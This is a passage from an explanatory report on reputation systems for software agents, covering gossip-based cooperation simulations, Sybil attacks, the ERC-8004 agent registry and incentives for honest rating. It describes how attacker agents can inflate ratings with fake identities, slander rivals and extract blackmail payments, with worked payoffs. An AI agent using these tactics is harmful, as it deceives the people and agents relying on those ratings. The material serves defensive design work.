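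MiniRep averaged 62.0 per cent on competition mathematics when three of the ten agents were attackers, compared with 54.4 per cent for the best alternative. Without attackers, it scored 66.8 per cent and the best alternative scored 59.3. Its lead was about the same either way, so it probably came mostly from choosing better answers rather than resisting attacks. When attackers first built a good record, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight programming tests, by at most three percentage points, and tied in two.

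A similar rule for gossip would require checking each report as well as the rater's record. When only A and B know whether B refused to help, a report of the refusal is harder to check than a mathematical answer.

### Judging the motive behind gossip

Listeners can also consider why an agent is telling them something. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) simulated 200 agents that met in random pairs for 10,000 rounds and gossiped about recent partners. Either all agents reported truthfully, or all said that every partner had defected. Listeners recognised the gossiper's motive with a fixed probability.

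In some populations, listeners believed all gossip. In others, listeners kept a single reputation for each agent, so they became more willing to help gossipers who seemed honest and less willing to help those who seemed malicious. In a third version, listeners kept a separate reputation for each agent as a gossiper and used it only to decide how much weight to give its reports. The table shows how cooperation changed from its starting level of about 50 per cent.

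| Gossip | Listeners think it is | Face value | Single reputation | Separate reputations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | Honest | Stays near 50% | Rises to 100% | Stays near 50% |
| Always true | Malicious | Stays near 50% | Collapses | Stays near 50% |
| Always negative | Malicious | Collapses | Collapses | Stays near 50% |
| Always negative | Honest | Collapses | Settles near 35% | Collapses |

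With a single reputation, honest gossipers get more help because they gossiped. Raters in Zhu and colleagues' game get no such reward. Slanderers get the same reward if listeners mistake them for honest, which is why cooperation survives at 35 per cent in the last row. Separate reputations protect honest gossipers whom others misjudge, but also remove the reward for honesty.

*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* recommends that listeners help gossipers who seem well-meaning and simply ignore the reports of those who don't. But its simulated agents could not change how they gossiped. Learners would have a reason to seem well-meaning, whether or not their reports were true.

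### Fake identities

All of these rules weaken if one agent can pose as many. A could enter a selection under 50 names, supply its own matching ratings for peer prediction, or discard an identity once others stop believing it.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005) proved that no useful symmetric reputation rule can stop an agent from gaining reputation by creating fake agents. A symmetric rule looks only at the pattern of ratings and ignores who the agents are. Suppose agent D has the best reputation in a group of ten. Agent A creates ten fake agents that rate one another exactly as the real ones do. A symmetric rule has to give the copy of D the same reputation as the real D, so A controls an agent with the top score.

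An asymmetric rule can start from agents the reader already trusts. Suppose C allows A three units of trust, which A can pass on but not increase. Any fake agents A creates then receive at most three units in total from C through A, however many there are and however highly they rate one another. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between software agents, relies on such a limit. However, an honest newcomer has no influence until someone C trusts vouches for it.

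### A registry where software agents rate one another

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for blockchain registries that let software agents find and rate one another. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent that accepted a client's task to authorise that client to rate it. This stops strangers from rating the agent, but the agent can still authorise fake clients of its own.

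A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, gives more detail. A client scores an agent from 0 to 100 and can revoke the score later, and anyone can attach a response, such as proof of a refund. According to the specification, fake identities can still inflate scores. ERC-8004 makes the ratings public and leaves others to work out which reviewers to trust.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the registries on three blockchains, which held over 150,000 ratings in total by 13 May 2026. They describe a different safeguard in the deployed version, which stops an agent's owner and operators from rating it. The owner and operators can still rate a rival, or rate their own agent from an address that the registry can't connect to them.

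| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

*AgentValve* reports that, in the same study, more than 98 per cent of ratings had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Among agents with ordinary scores, a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent above a threshold of 90.

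Readers can protect themselves by choosing whose ratings to count. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, tells them to name at least one reviewer when they request a summary. This is the kind of asymmetric rule that Cheng and Friedman's result calls for, but readers still have to know which reviewers to trust.

### What raters stop doing when they have nothing at stake

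A rater that gains nothing from its ratings has no reason to lie or to put effort into being accurate. In the peer-prediction example, a rater that says "good" without dealing with B earns 0.8375 on average if the others are honest, compared with 0.85 for one that finds out how B behaves. If finding out takes 0.1 points of effort, the program has to multiply the payments by at least eight to make it worthwhile. De Rossi and colleagues listed incentives to give feedback only as a possible future addition to ERC-8004.

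Punishing false reports can also discourage true ones. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that dishonest raters lose a deposit, some of their reputation and access to future work. Its experiments measure how well the system detects attacks and how fast it runs, but not whether raters become more honest.

If slander earns a rater two points and the system catches one lie in ten, lying is unprofitable only if a rater who is caught forfeits a deposit of more than 20 points. But if the system wrongly punishes one honest report in a hundred, honest raters lose 0.2 points per report on average. Hu and colleagues propose rewarding honest raters with better access to work, because without some reward a victim does better to stay silent.

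Full impartiality, where nothing A reports can change how others treat A, would also remove the deterrent that protects A. A's ratings don't need to affect A's own chances when C chooses an agent for a job, but in the donation game, B may help A only because A can report a refusal.

Designers could keep the deterrent and limit how much harm one report can do. As in the earlier calculations, a report that takes one donation from B deters refusal if the probability q that others believe it is at least about 0.22. A higher q makes threats and slander more profitable.

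When q is 0.8, a blackmailer can demand up to 3.6 points from B. At the minimum q, it can demand only one point, which is what ordinary help takes. The gain from slandering a rival is 2.5q, so the same reduction in q lowers it from two points to about 0.56.

This minimum works only if every refusal leads to a report. If half the victims stay silent, q has to be twice as high to deter refusal, and a blackmailer can then demand two points.
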